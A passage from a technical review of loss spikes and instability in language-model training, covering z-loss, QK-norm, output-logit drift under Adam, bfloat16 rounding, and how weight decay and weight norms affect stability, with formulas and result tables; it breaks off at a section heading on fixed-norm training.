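Loss spikes interrupted the training of PaLM, a language model that Google introduced in 2022. Its engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Chen and colleagues add that when the engineers replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, the spikes did not return, so the batches alone could not have caused them.

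The PaLM team also saw the output logits drift far away from the log-probabilities. If $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the denominator of softmax, the two differ by

$$z_c - \log p_c = \log Z$$

for every token $c$. The team therefore added a penalty, the z-loss, which keeps $\log Z$ near zero:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \log^2 Z, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

With the logits 9, −9 and −9, $\log Z$ is 9 and the penalty is 0.0081. Subtracting 9 from every logit gives 0, −18 and −18, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and reduces the penalty to almost zero. A network can shrink the penalty this way without fitting the data any worse, so unlike cosine logits, the z-loss does not impose a floor on the training loss.

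The z-loss does not bound the margin between the correct token's logit and the others. Its gradient for token $j$ is $2\lambda\, p_j \log Z$, which is close to zero for an improbable token, so the logits of wrong tokens can keep falling while the correct token's logit stays near zero.

Many teams adopted the z-loss without clear evidence of what it prevented in their own runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used PaLM's coefficient and reports that two implementations of the z-loss returned the same loss but different gradients. The difference did not affect the cross-entropy loss, but the team retrained from the point where the implementations diverged. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) reports that it was unclear whether the z-loss stabilised training, but that it was useful for monitoring because it often reacted more strongly to bugs than other measurements did. Chen and colleagues cite more recent tests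 by the open-source project Marin, in which removing the z-loss made results substantially worse.

### Reproducing the failures in small models

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced these large-model failures in small language models, which take less compute to study. They trained the small models at learning rates up to 0.3, hundreds of times higher than in ordinary large runs. They focused on slow divergence rather than brief spikes.

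To compare remedies, they measured learning-rate sensitivity. This is the average, over learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, of how far the final loss lies above the best one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \left[\min(L(\eta), L_0) - L_{\text{best}}\right]$$

Here $L(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, and $L_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the contribution of a diverged run.

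The output logits of a model with 2.4 million weights, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, became very negative toward the end of training, and the loss rose. Without weight decay, this happened at every model size, and the z-loss prevented it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

Their results on Adam's $\epsilon$ conflict with the remedy for slingshots. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ removed the spikes in the small networks of 2022, but an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ made the loss diverge in a language model with 4.8 billion weights, trained at a learning rate of 0.3. Lowering $\epsilon$ from the default $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved this model's loss. Its typical gradient had shrunk to about $10^{-8}$, so the default $\epsilon$ was already making Adam's steps too small.

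Wortsman and colleagues suspect that growing norms caused this shrinkage. If the features entering the last LayerNorm grow in norm, the gradients passing back through it shrink in proportion.

### QK-norm and the logits inside attention

The other failure occurs in the attention layers. For every token, attention compares a query vector $q_i$ with the key vectors $k_j$ of the tokens it can see, and softmax turns the results into weights that decide how much the model takes from each of them. With $d$ entries per vector, the attention logits are

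$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Nothing limits the length of the queries and keys, so the attention logits computed from them can grow very large. Wortsman and colleagues found that every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the growth of this logit with model size, predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training one.

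QK-norm applies LayerNorm to every query and key before the comparison. Each vector then has a norm of $\sqrt{d}$, so

$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{d}\,\cos(q_i, k_j)$$

This is a cosine logit with a temperature of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For vectors with 64 entries, the temperature is 0.125 and no attention logit can exceed 8. LayerNorm often includes a learned scale, which can loosen this bound.

Bounding the attention logits does little harm, because attention has no target probabilities and so the bound doesn't set a minimum loss. Even with logits limited to between −8 and 8, one token among 512 could receive more than 99.99% of the attention. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but a model with 1.2 billion weights and QK-norm trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3.

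Experiments on attention provide better evidence against large norms than the slingshot experiments of 2022, because Wortsman and colleagues changed the size of the logits directly. They rescaled the queries and keys of a model with 10 million weights to set its attention logits to a chosen size. The loss got worse when the logits reached about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention layers.

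Softmax saturation does not seem to cause the failure, since it also occurred in a version of attention without softmax. A suspected cause of the attention logits' fast growth is that they depend on the product of the query weights and the key weights.

### How Adam moves the average token vector

The output layer has a different problem. The gradients of its token vectors add up to zero, but Adam's updates may not, because Adam scales each weight's update separately.

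Suppose one weight in each of three token vectors is updated, and the average gradients of these weights are −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, with divisors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Dividing gives −0.3, 0.4 and 1, which add up to 1.1. The average of the three weights therefore changes by about −0.37 times the learning rate in this step.

The divisors are so uneven in language models because a few tokens make up most of any text. A rare token's vector usually gets tiny gradients, so its divisor is small and its updates are large relative to its gradients. This effect was smaller in the classification tasks of the previous sections because all classes were about equally frequent.

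In exact arithmetic, this drift would not change the probabilities or the gradients of the token vectors, because the average token vector $\bar w$ adds the same number, $\bar w \cdot h$, to every logit. It would not change the gradient of the features either, because its contribution, $\bar w \sum_c (p_c - y_c)$, is zero by the zero-sum property. Adam would therefore take the same steps with and without the drift if there is no weight decay and the model does not also use the token vectors to read its input.

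Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the logits 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits should not change the probabilities, but bfloat16 rounds −1,025 and −1,024 to the same number, so both probabilities become 0.5.

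Standard softmax code first subtracts the largest logit, but this cannot recover differences between logits that have already been lost. Unlike softmax collapse, which affects only confident predictions, a large average logit also damages predictions the model is unsure about.

### Subtracting the average

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, proposed $\mu$-centering, which subtracts the average token vector from all token vectors after every training step. They also tested a softer version, $\mu$-loss, which adds $10^{-4}$ times the squared norm of the average vector to the loss.

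In one of their trained models, the dot products between the token vectors and the average vector ranged from −2.9 to 9.6. Centering shifts this range to −7.8 to 4.7, which lowers the largest absolute value from 9.6 to 7.8. This reduction is modest, but it grows with the drift. Centering does not shorten the parts of the token vectors that distinguish one token from another, so it does not limit the margin.

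They compared these methods with the z-loss and with soft-capping, which the language model Gemma 2 uses. Soft-capping replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Margins can still reach about 49 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so soft-capping does not rule out softmax collapse. It does discourage a large shift common to all logits, because the differences between logits shrink near the cap.

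They trained models of five sizes for 100,000 steps at the seven learning rates that Wortsman and colleagues had used. The table gives learning-rate sensitivity, where lower is better.

| Weights | No remedy | Soft-capping | z-loss | $\mu$-loss | $\mu$-centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
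| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

The remedies widened the range of learning rates at which training worked, but they did not produce better models, since every method reached the same loss to within 0.01 at its best learning rate. The z-loss was less reliable than the others, and training with it sometimes diverged at high learning rates. In the largest model it added 0.8% to the training time, compared with 0.3% for $\mu$-centering.

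These runs used no weight decay, and the models in the table have separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so $\mu$-centering would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. Its large effect on stability is therefore strong evidence that the drift causes training to fail through rounding error, although Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller logits.

### Divergence late in long runs

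Chen and colleagues tested the role of rounding directly. They studied late divergences from which training never recovers, which they call time-bomb spikes. To provoke them, they used high learning rates and long training runs. They trained their models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as many as a common rule for efficient training recommends. All their models used QK-norm, to rule out the attention failure.

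In models with 28 million weights, they varied only the precision of the output layer, using float32, the usual mixed setting (float32 weights, bfloat16 multiplication) or bfloat16. The table shows how many of five runs deteriorated at each precision and learning rate. A dash means they report no runs for that combination.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
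| float32 throughout | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

They also recomputed the logits in float32 from the same features and measured how much the bfloat16 logits differed from these. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The norm of the logits also grew in the five float32 runs, but all five stayed stable, so growth of the logits is not enough to cause this failure.

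The comparison between float32 and the mixed setting is cleaner because it changes only the precision of the multiplication and its gradients. Storing the weights in bfloat16 adds another error, since small weight updates can be lost to rounding.

Chen and colleagues also prevented the drift by training the output layer with SGD with momentum and the rest of the model with AdamW. Unlike AdamW, SGD does not divide each parameter's update by a separate number, so its updates to the token vectors add up to zero and the average vector does not move. The norm of the logits and the rounding error then stayed almost flat, even in mixed precision.

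SGD lacks Adam's division, which also helps the model learn rare tokens. Chen and colleagues compensated with a momentum of 0.99, which multiplies a steady gradient by 100, whereas the usual 0.9 multiplies it by 10. The next table gives the final loss on unseen text for models with 404 million weights, whose normalisation layers had no learned scale. Leaving out the scale makes brief spikes more common. An asterisk marks runs in which the loss spiked and never recovered.

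| Method | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.175 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW throughout | 3.295 | 3.248 | 11.125* | 11.006* | 28.241* |
| $\mu$-centering | 3.172 | 3.221 | 3.231 | 5.144* | 7.115* |
| z-loss | 3.161 | 3.213 | 3.249 | 3.289 | 6.588* |
| SGD on the output layer | 3.186 | 3.180 | 3.173 | 3.169 | 3.167 |

SGD was stable at every learning rate, but z-loss and $\mu$-centering reached a slightly lower loss at 0.1. When the whole output layer used bfloat16, SGD stayed stable but ended with a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies.

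In the 28-million-weight models, the z-loss, $\mu$-centering and SGD all prevented the late failure and kept the rounding error small. Chen and colleagues conclude that all three methods work by keeping this error small. The conclusion is convincing for these models because float32 also prevented the failure, and it reduced only the error while the logits kept growing. Without the float32 result, the evidence would be weak, because any method that keeps the logits small also keeps their rounding error small.

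Running the output layer in float32 is the most direct remedy, but it adds the most overhead because it slows one of the largest multiplications in the model and doubles the memory the logits need.

Ordinary training runs seem much safer than these experiments. The 3.7-billion-weight model of *K2-Horizon* was trained on about 5,800 tokens per weight, ten times as many as the models in the precision test, and its engineers rolled it back only once. Its learning rate was 250 times lower than the highest in that test, and it used weight decay, which delays this kind of failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models at normal learning rates.

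### When a more precise loss makes the logits grow faster

A test by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained a language model with 110 million weights for 100,000 steps without weight decay. The average logit reached 183 when they computed the loss in float32, as usual, and 498 when they computed only the loss in float64.

They attribute the difference to the direction of the drift. In classification with equally frequent classes, rounding error in the loss pushes the average class vector away from the features, and the two grow in opposite directions. In a language model, the vectors of frequent tokens already make the average vector large, and features and token vectors pull each other in the same direction. Rounding error then slows this growth, and a float64 loss removes that restraint. Removing the average token vector stabilised the logits. This shows that the growth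 depends on the average, but it does not show that rounding restrains the growth.

Chen and colleagues did not find this slowing effect. When they replaced the standard loss with the corrected loss of Barron and colleagues, which also removes the rounding error, the logits grew at about the same rate for most of training. Their models were smaller and trained at a very high learning rate, so the two results may not be comparable.

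A language model multiplies features by token vectors to get the logits, then computes the loss from them. Chen and colleagues raised the precision of the multiplication, and Liu and colleagues raised the precision of the loss calculation.

Neither change stopped the growth, which comes from Adam and the uneven token frequencies. Using float32 for the first step, the multiplication, makes the growth harmless. Using float64 for the second step cannot restore differences that the multiplication has already rounded away. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1 apart near 183 and 2 apart near 498, so the faster growth would make the rounding worse. Liu and colleagues saw no slingshots in their language model despite the growth.

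The z-loss would have prevented logits of this size. With their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an average logit of 183 implies a $\log Z$ of at least 194. The penalty would be at least 3.8, more than the cross-entropy loss of a typical model of this size.

Researchers also disagree about the sign of the drift. Wortsman and colleagues saw logits become very negative, while Liu and colleagues saw them become very positive. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the negative drift in two software frameworks. They suspect it depends on Google's TPU chips or on unreported details of the code.

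They also suggest that only Google's model reports discuss the problem, but the OLMo 2 and PLaMo teams, which are outside Google, describe the same remedy. A number's sign hardly matters for rounding, because the gaps between neighboring bfloat16 values depend only on their magnitude.

### Spike counts in large runs

Brief loss spikes are common in large runs, but it is much less clear that output logits cause them. The K2-Horizon engineers counted spikes in all six of their models. They used the first section's threshold of five typical fluctuations and considered a spike over once the loss had stayed below two typical fluctuations for three steps. The table separately lists spikes in training that the engineers discarded when they rolled back to an earlier checkpoint.

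| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded training | Share in the first 40% of steps | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
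| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

In the engineers' previous model, *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. They suspect that the learning rate explains the difference. It fell gradually for K2-V2 and the 0.9B model but stayed at its peak in the other runs. The later stages of the 375B model's training support this, with only 12 spike episodes in 57,000 steps as the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and stayed there, but the data changed at the same time.

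The data alone cannot explain the spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on identical batches at every step, with the same learning rate and weight decay, yet one had 225 spikes in its final run and the other had 30. Their architectures differ in that the 36B model activates only part of its weights for each token.

The engineers tried to reduce spikes by bounding the features more tightly. Their usual normalisation fixes the norm of a feature vector with $d$ entries at $\sqrt d$, but a single entry can still be that large. In four of the models, they split each vector into two or four groups and normalised each group separately, which limits an entry to the square root of the group's size. They report that this made training substantially more stable. The results from the final runs are mixed, since the 7B model had the tightest bound on its entries but also the most spikes.

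The gradient norm helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when an increase of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm roughly doubled the odds of a spike. The spike may already have begun by then, so the gradient norm provided almost no warning.

Engineers mostly treat these spikes as something to recover from. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-weight model, concludes that spikes are hard to eliminate completely. When the loss jumps, the team skips the update and mixes the data back into later batches. The team reports that this improved the model's results, but in experiments by Chen and colleagues, skipping bad batches only postponed the next spike.

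### Spikes that output logits do not explain

Chen and colleagues also studied brief spikes in the loss, in models whose normalisation layers had no learned scale. A few tokens caused most of each spike. At one peak, a model with 162 million weights had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". It gave an unrelated word fragment a logit of 782, which led to a loss of 610 on that token. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7.

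The average output logit swung sharply during these spikes, but the swings may be a symptom of the spikes rather than their cause. With $\mu$-centering the average logit is always zero, yet in the 404-million-weight models the share of training steps that counted as spikes fell only from 0.085% to 0.064%, a difference within the variation between runs. With the z-loss the share was 0.106%. Both remedies lowered the final loss considerably, so they prevented damage even where they did not reduce the number of spikes.

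Adding a learned scale to the normalisation layers removed the brief spikes in all five pairs of runs, and the logits grew much less. Many modern language models have such a scale, so this kind of spike may be uncommon in them. If so, the spikes in the largest runs would be unexplained.

Training can also become unstable for reasons that do not involve output logits. Chen and colleagues mention a separate study that traced instability late in training to bfloat16 rounding in the gradients of attention layers. Adam can also cause spikes, even when minimizing a parabola, because its divisor changes slowly.

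Large weights can also cause a loss spike directly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* gives an example in which gradient descent fits the product $w_1 w_2$ of two weights to a target. The curvature at a solution is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so it grows with the weights. Each step overshoots when the curvature exceeds the stability limit of $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In one run with $\eta = 0.95$, the loss rose tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settled at a point where the curvature was 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11. Nobody has shown whether the spikes of large models arise this way.

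Some spikes recur when engineers resume from the same checkpoint, as one did in the 375B run. To test whether output-layer rounding or the drift causes such a spike, engineers could resume from the checkpoint with the output layer in float32, and again with the average token vector removed. If the spike came back both times, neither would be its cause.

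## 2017 to 2026: weight decay and norms that become too small

Weight decay, a seemingly natural remedy for output and attention logits that grow too large, can cause loss spikes when applied to scale-invariant weights, which are usually followed by a normalisation layer. It shrinks these weights, and each training step turns shorter weights by a larger angle.

### Why halving the norm quadruples the curvature

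Let $u$ be the scale-invariant weights of a network and $v$ all its other weights, so that $L(cu, v) = L(u, v)$ for every positive number $c$, where $L$ is the loss. Differentiating the left side with respect to $u$ brings out a factor of $c$ each time. If $H(u)$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $u$, differentiating twice gives

$$c^2 H(cu) = H(u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad H(cu) = \frac{H(u)}{c^2}$$

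With $c = 1/2$, every curvature within these weights becomes four times larger, although the network computes the same function as before.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, had already noted this scaling. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, extended it to networks in which only some weights are scale-invariant. Directions that change only $u$ count toward the sharpness of the whole network, so it is at least as large as the sharpness within $u$. When they shrank the scale-invariant weights of a trained ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, its sharpness rose steeply.

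### The balance between gradients and decay

Van Laarhoven showed that weight decay cannot make a normalised network simpler, because shrinking the weights does not change its output. Decay instead raises the effective learning rate, so penalising the weights does not necessarily make training more stable.

Under SGD, two forces determine the norm of scale-invariant weights. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each step adds $\eta^2 g_1^2 / \|w\|^2$ to the squared norm, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_1$ is the size of the gradient at norm 1. Weight decay with setting $\lambda$ removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two cancel when

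$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\, g_1^2}{2\lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and $g_1 = 1$, the weight norm settles at about 3.2. Each step then turns the weights by $\eta g_1/\|w\|^2 = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, or 0.01 radians, regardless of the gradient's size.

This balance keeps the network learning. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without decay, the effective learning rate of a 32-layer image network fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs. With decay, it stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule.

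But the norm at which the forces balance depends on the gradient. If $g_1$ falls a hundredfold after the network has fitted its data, that norm falls tenfold, which by itself would raise the curvature a hundredfold. Under cross-entropy, the curvature at norm 1 also falls, and the two effects would cancel if it fell as fast as the gradient. With many examples, however, the curvature at norm 1 can fall more slowly.

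### Periodic jumps

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, trained image networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, using SGD and a weight decay of 0.001. The loss jumped at fairly regular intervals. In the main experiments they froze the last layer, so that all the trained weights were scale-invariant, and found that each cycle had three phases:

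1. The loss is high, and large gradients lengthen the weights faster than decay shrinks them.
2. The network fits nearly all its training data, gradients become small, and decay shrinks the weights.
3. The weights become so short that a few large steps throw the network out of the low-loss region. Large gradients return and lengthen the weights again, which ends the instability.

The length of each cycle is consistent with the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.01, decay removes one hundred-thousandth of each weight per step, which without gradients would halve the norm in about 69,000 steps, or 177 epochs. In that run, the loss jumped at about epoch 200. Higher learning rates and stronger decay both shortened the cycles.

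Lobacheva and colleagues also rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every step. The periodic jumps disappeared, and training either converged or stayed at a high loss, depending on the norm's value. When they fixed the norm from epoch 180 onward, starting shortly before a jump, the loss rose only once. This is strong evidence that the changing norm causes the cycle.

These periodic jumps look like slingshots on a loss curve, but the scale-invariant weights shrink before them, whereas the classifier's norm grows before a slingshot. Periodic jumps also occur under plain SGD, which does not produce slingshots.

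The jumps continued when the team added momentum, data augmentation and a trainable last layer, but they came much later because augmented data take longer to fit. Falling learning rates and shorter training runs help explain why engineers had rarely noticed the jumps.

Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, held the total norm fixed and varied the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Low rates led to convergence. At medium rates the loss hovered around a constant level, and at high rates the network did no better than guessing. They reproduced this with a simple function:

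$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i \frac{x_i^2}{x_i^2 + y_i^2}$$

Gradient descent can converge on the minimum only if the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$, is below one over the sum of the coefficients $\alpha_i$. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, the limit is 1/7, or about 0.143, and rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 produced the three kinds of behaviour. The norm must therefore satisfy $\|w\| > \sqrt{7\eta}$, which is 0.84 at a learning rate of 0.1.

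With weight decay and a weight norm that was free to change, the loss jumped periodically at the highest learning rates that still allowed convergence. At higher rates, it settled at a steady, higher value. Kodryan and colleagues suggest that this difference is why some earlier researchers reported a stable equilibrium and others reported repeated instability.

### The critical weight norm

Li and colleagues turned the stability limit of gradient descent into a minimum norm for each scale-invariant part of a network. They define its intrinsic curvature as

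$$\rho = \|u\|^2 \, \lambda_{\max}(H(u))$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This number does not change when the weights shrink without turning, because the two factors change in opposite directions. At any other norm $\|w\|$ the sharpness is $\rho/\|w\|^2$, and gradient descent is stable only if this is at most $2/\eta$. The smallest stable norm is therefore

$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}$$

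Suppose the learning rate is 0.03, the weight norm is 4 and the sharpness is 5, far below the limit of 66.7. The intrinsic curvature is $16 \times 5 = 80$, and the critical norm is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 80 / 2}$, or about 1.1. Shrinking the norm from 4 to 1.1 raises the sharpness from 5 to 66.7. With zero gradients, this would take about 430 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 and about 86,000 steps at 0.0005.

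Crossing this boundary makes the weights unstable in at least one direction, but the loss need not rise at once. Li and colleagues therefore also define a spike boundary, which uses the curvature along the gradient, $\lambda_g$, in place of the largest curvature. One step changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta \|g\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{\eta \lambda_g}{2}\right)$$

so the loss rises when $\lambda_g$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

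They compared different strengths of decay in several networks:

| Network | Optimiser and learning rate | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits (MNIST), no normalisation | SGD, 0.003 | 0 to 0.03 | no comparable spikes |
| The same with BatchNorm or LayerNorm | SGD, 0.003 | 0 to 0.03 | larger spikes with stronger decay |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | SGD, 0.003 | varied | more spikes with stronger decay |
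| Transformer with 187 million weights, 100 billion tokens | AdamW, peak of 0.001 | 0, 0.5 and 1 | more spikes with stronger decay |

In smaller networks, they repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. Of 615 instabilities, 606 followed a crossing of the spike boundary, and every crossing was followed by an instability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the boundary is recalculated from the current curvature. A crossing therefore means that the curvature along the gradient has passed $2/\eta$, the point where a step starts to raise the loss. The count does not show whether shrinking weights or rising intrinsic curvature caused the crossing.

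The experiments that changed the decay give more evidence about the cause. When Li and colleagues applied decay only to the output layer, which was not scale-invariant, pronounced spikes disappeared even with a high learning rate and strong decay. In the 187-million-weight transformer, switching off decay in the fully connected blocks reduced the number of spikes and lowered the loss.

However, the transformer results do not test the formula for the critical norm. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally break exact scale invariance, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their boundary describes transformers.

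### How strong the decay was

Decay settings of 0.5 and 1 are much higher than usual. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists three large language models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that were trained with a decay of 0.1 and peak learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.00025. At those peak rates, decay removed 0.002% to 0.0025% of each weight per step. In the spiking transformer runs, it removed 0.05% or 0.1%, 20 to 50 times as much.

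The gap in step size is smaller, because the angle per step at equilibrium grows only as the square root of $\eta\lambda$. For perpendicular steps, this angle would be 0.045 radians at the strongest setting and about 0.006 to 0.007 in the three large models. Ordinary runs may therefore stay well above the critical norm, but nobody has measured whether they do.

The strongest setting in the 2022 weight-decay sweep also removed 0.1% of each weight per step. Weight norms that became too small may therefore have contributed, along with rounding error, to the jumps that remained at that setting.

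### Delayed spikes without weight decay

The norm of the weights can also be too small without ever shrinking. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear model whose output is a learned scale $\alpha$ times a normalised prediction in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*. They used squared error, full-batch gradient descent and no weight decay, and their clearest results are for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance.

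Let $\hat w$ be the best solution and $r$ the tangent of the angle between it and the weights $w$. When the angle is small, each step multiplies $r$ by about $|\hat\eta - 1|$, where

$$\hat\eta \approx \frac{\eta\,\alpha\,\|\hat w\|}{\|w\|^2}$$

The angle shrinks as long as $\hat\eta$ is below 2. But $\alpha$ starts small and grows toward $\|\hat w\|$, so $\hat\eta$ rises while the model improves.

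Suppose $\|\hat w\| = 1$ and $\eta/\|w\|^2 = 2.5$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $\hat\eta$ is 0.5 and each step halves the error in direction. When $\alpha$ passes 0.8, $\hat\eta$ exceeds 2 and the error starts to grow, by a factor per step that rises to 1.5 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The larger error increases $\|w\|$, which lowers $\hat\eta$ and ends the instability.

Gao and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is below $2/\|\hat w\|^2$. Rearranging this condition gives the critical norm of Li and colleagues, with an intrinsic curvature of $\|\hat w\|^2$. Gao and colleagues also state conditions that guarantee a delayed rise when the ratio is above $8/\|\hat w\|^2$. These include an upper limit that, as printed, seems to exclude every such ratio, so the update equations support the mechanism better than this theorem does. Gao and colleagues present their work as a study of one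 possible mechanism, not a general explanation of spikes in neural networks.

### Scaling decay with the learning rate

Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training but keep the decay setting constant. If an optimiser takes perpendicular steps of length $\eta s$, the norm settles where

$$\|w\| = s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

A tenfold drop in the learning rate lowers this norm by a factor of 3.2. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) proposed multiplying the decay setting $\lambda$ by $\eta/\eta_{\max}$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. The learning rate then cancels out, so the norm settles at the same value, $s\sqrt{\eta_{\max}/(2\lambda)}$, throughout training.

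Defazio tested the rule on a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens. With ordinary AdamW, the weight norm fell rapidly and the gradient norm more than doubled toward the end. Scaled decay kept the weight norm far more stable, removed most of the late rise in the gradient norm and lowered the loss.

Apte tested the same rule with Muon, an optimiser that gives the update of each weight matrix a nearly fixed size. In the largest model, the typical weight fell by about 60% from its peak under constant decay but stayed almost level under scaled decay. By the end it was 5.4 times larger with scaled decay. All four models reached a lower loss on unseen text:

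| Weights | Loss, constant decay | Loss, scaled decay | Steps saved in reaching the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 265 million | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520 million | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932 million | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

These results show that scaled decay prevents norms from collapsing and improves the loss, but neither author tested whether it prevents spikes. A falling learning rate already makes steps smaller, which offsets part of the danger from smaller weight norms. At a constant learning rate, scaled decay is identical to ordinary decay, so it would not have changed the periodic jumps that Lobacheva and colleagues reported or the spikes in the MNIST networks.

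### When decay and smaller norms help

Weight decay can also make training steadier. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent on a subset of CIFAR-10. Decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every network, and in convolutional networks it damped the swings around the stability limit. In a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay of 0.02, sharpness settled at about 80, below the limit of 100. The loss still fell unevenly, so the lower sharpness did not mean that training had left the edge of stability.

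This is compatible with the spikes in normalised networks, because when weights are not scale-invariant, curvature usually falls as their norm falls, as in the earlier example of fitting a product of two weights.

Small weight norms early in training can be useful even in normalised language models. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and applied a decay of 0.15 only during the first 44% of training. When the decay stopped, the norms were 12% to 16% of those in a run without decay, and the loss was 0.26 higher. The loss fell below that of the other run after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 lower.

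Smaller weight norms made relative steps larger for the rest of training. In smaller models, resetting the norms when decay ended removed most of the benefit. A decay window that started after 60% of training worsened the final loss in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The best norm therefore depends on the learning rate and the stage of training, and a safe norm can still be too large for fast learning.

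### Which weights need which bound

An upper bound makes sense for weights whose norm directly increases logits: the classifier with ordinary logits, the output layer of a language model, and the query and key weights in attention without QK-norm. Growth in these norms can lead to rounding error or oversized attention logits. The size of the logits or their common shift needs to be bounded, which does not always require bounding the norm.

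Weights before a normalisation layer need a lower bound on their norm, because training becomes unstable when the norm is too small for the learning rate. Large norms don't make the loss sharper, but they slow learning and still need some control, because without weight decay the effective learning rate can fall too far.

Some remedies for large norms make weights scale-invariant, so the norms of those weights can then become too small. Cosine logits do this to the class vectors, and QK-norm has much the same effect on the query and key weights.

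The usual recipe for large models does not follow this division. The three models that Apte lists were trained with weight decay on the matrices inside the transformer, many of which are close to scale-invariant, but not on the output layer. Fixing the norms of the inner matrices instead of using decay would bound those norms both below and above.

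## 2024 to 2026: training with fixed weight norms

Under weight decay, the norm of a scale-invariant matrix settles where growth from updates balances shrinkage from decay, at a level that depends on the learning rate and the gradients. Fixed-norm training instead rescales the weights to a constant norm after every step. Lobacheva and colleagues used it in 2021 to eliminate periodic loss jumps in image networks. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language models, mostly to train them faster.

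### From nGPT to Hyperball

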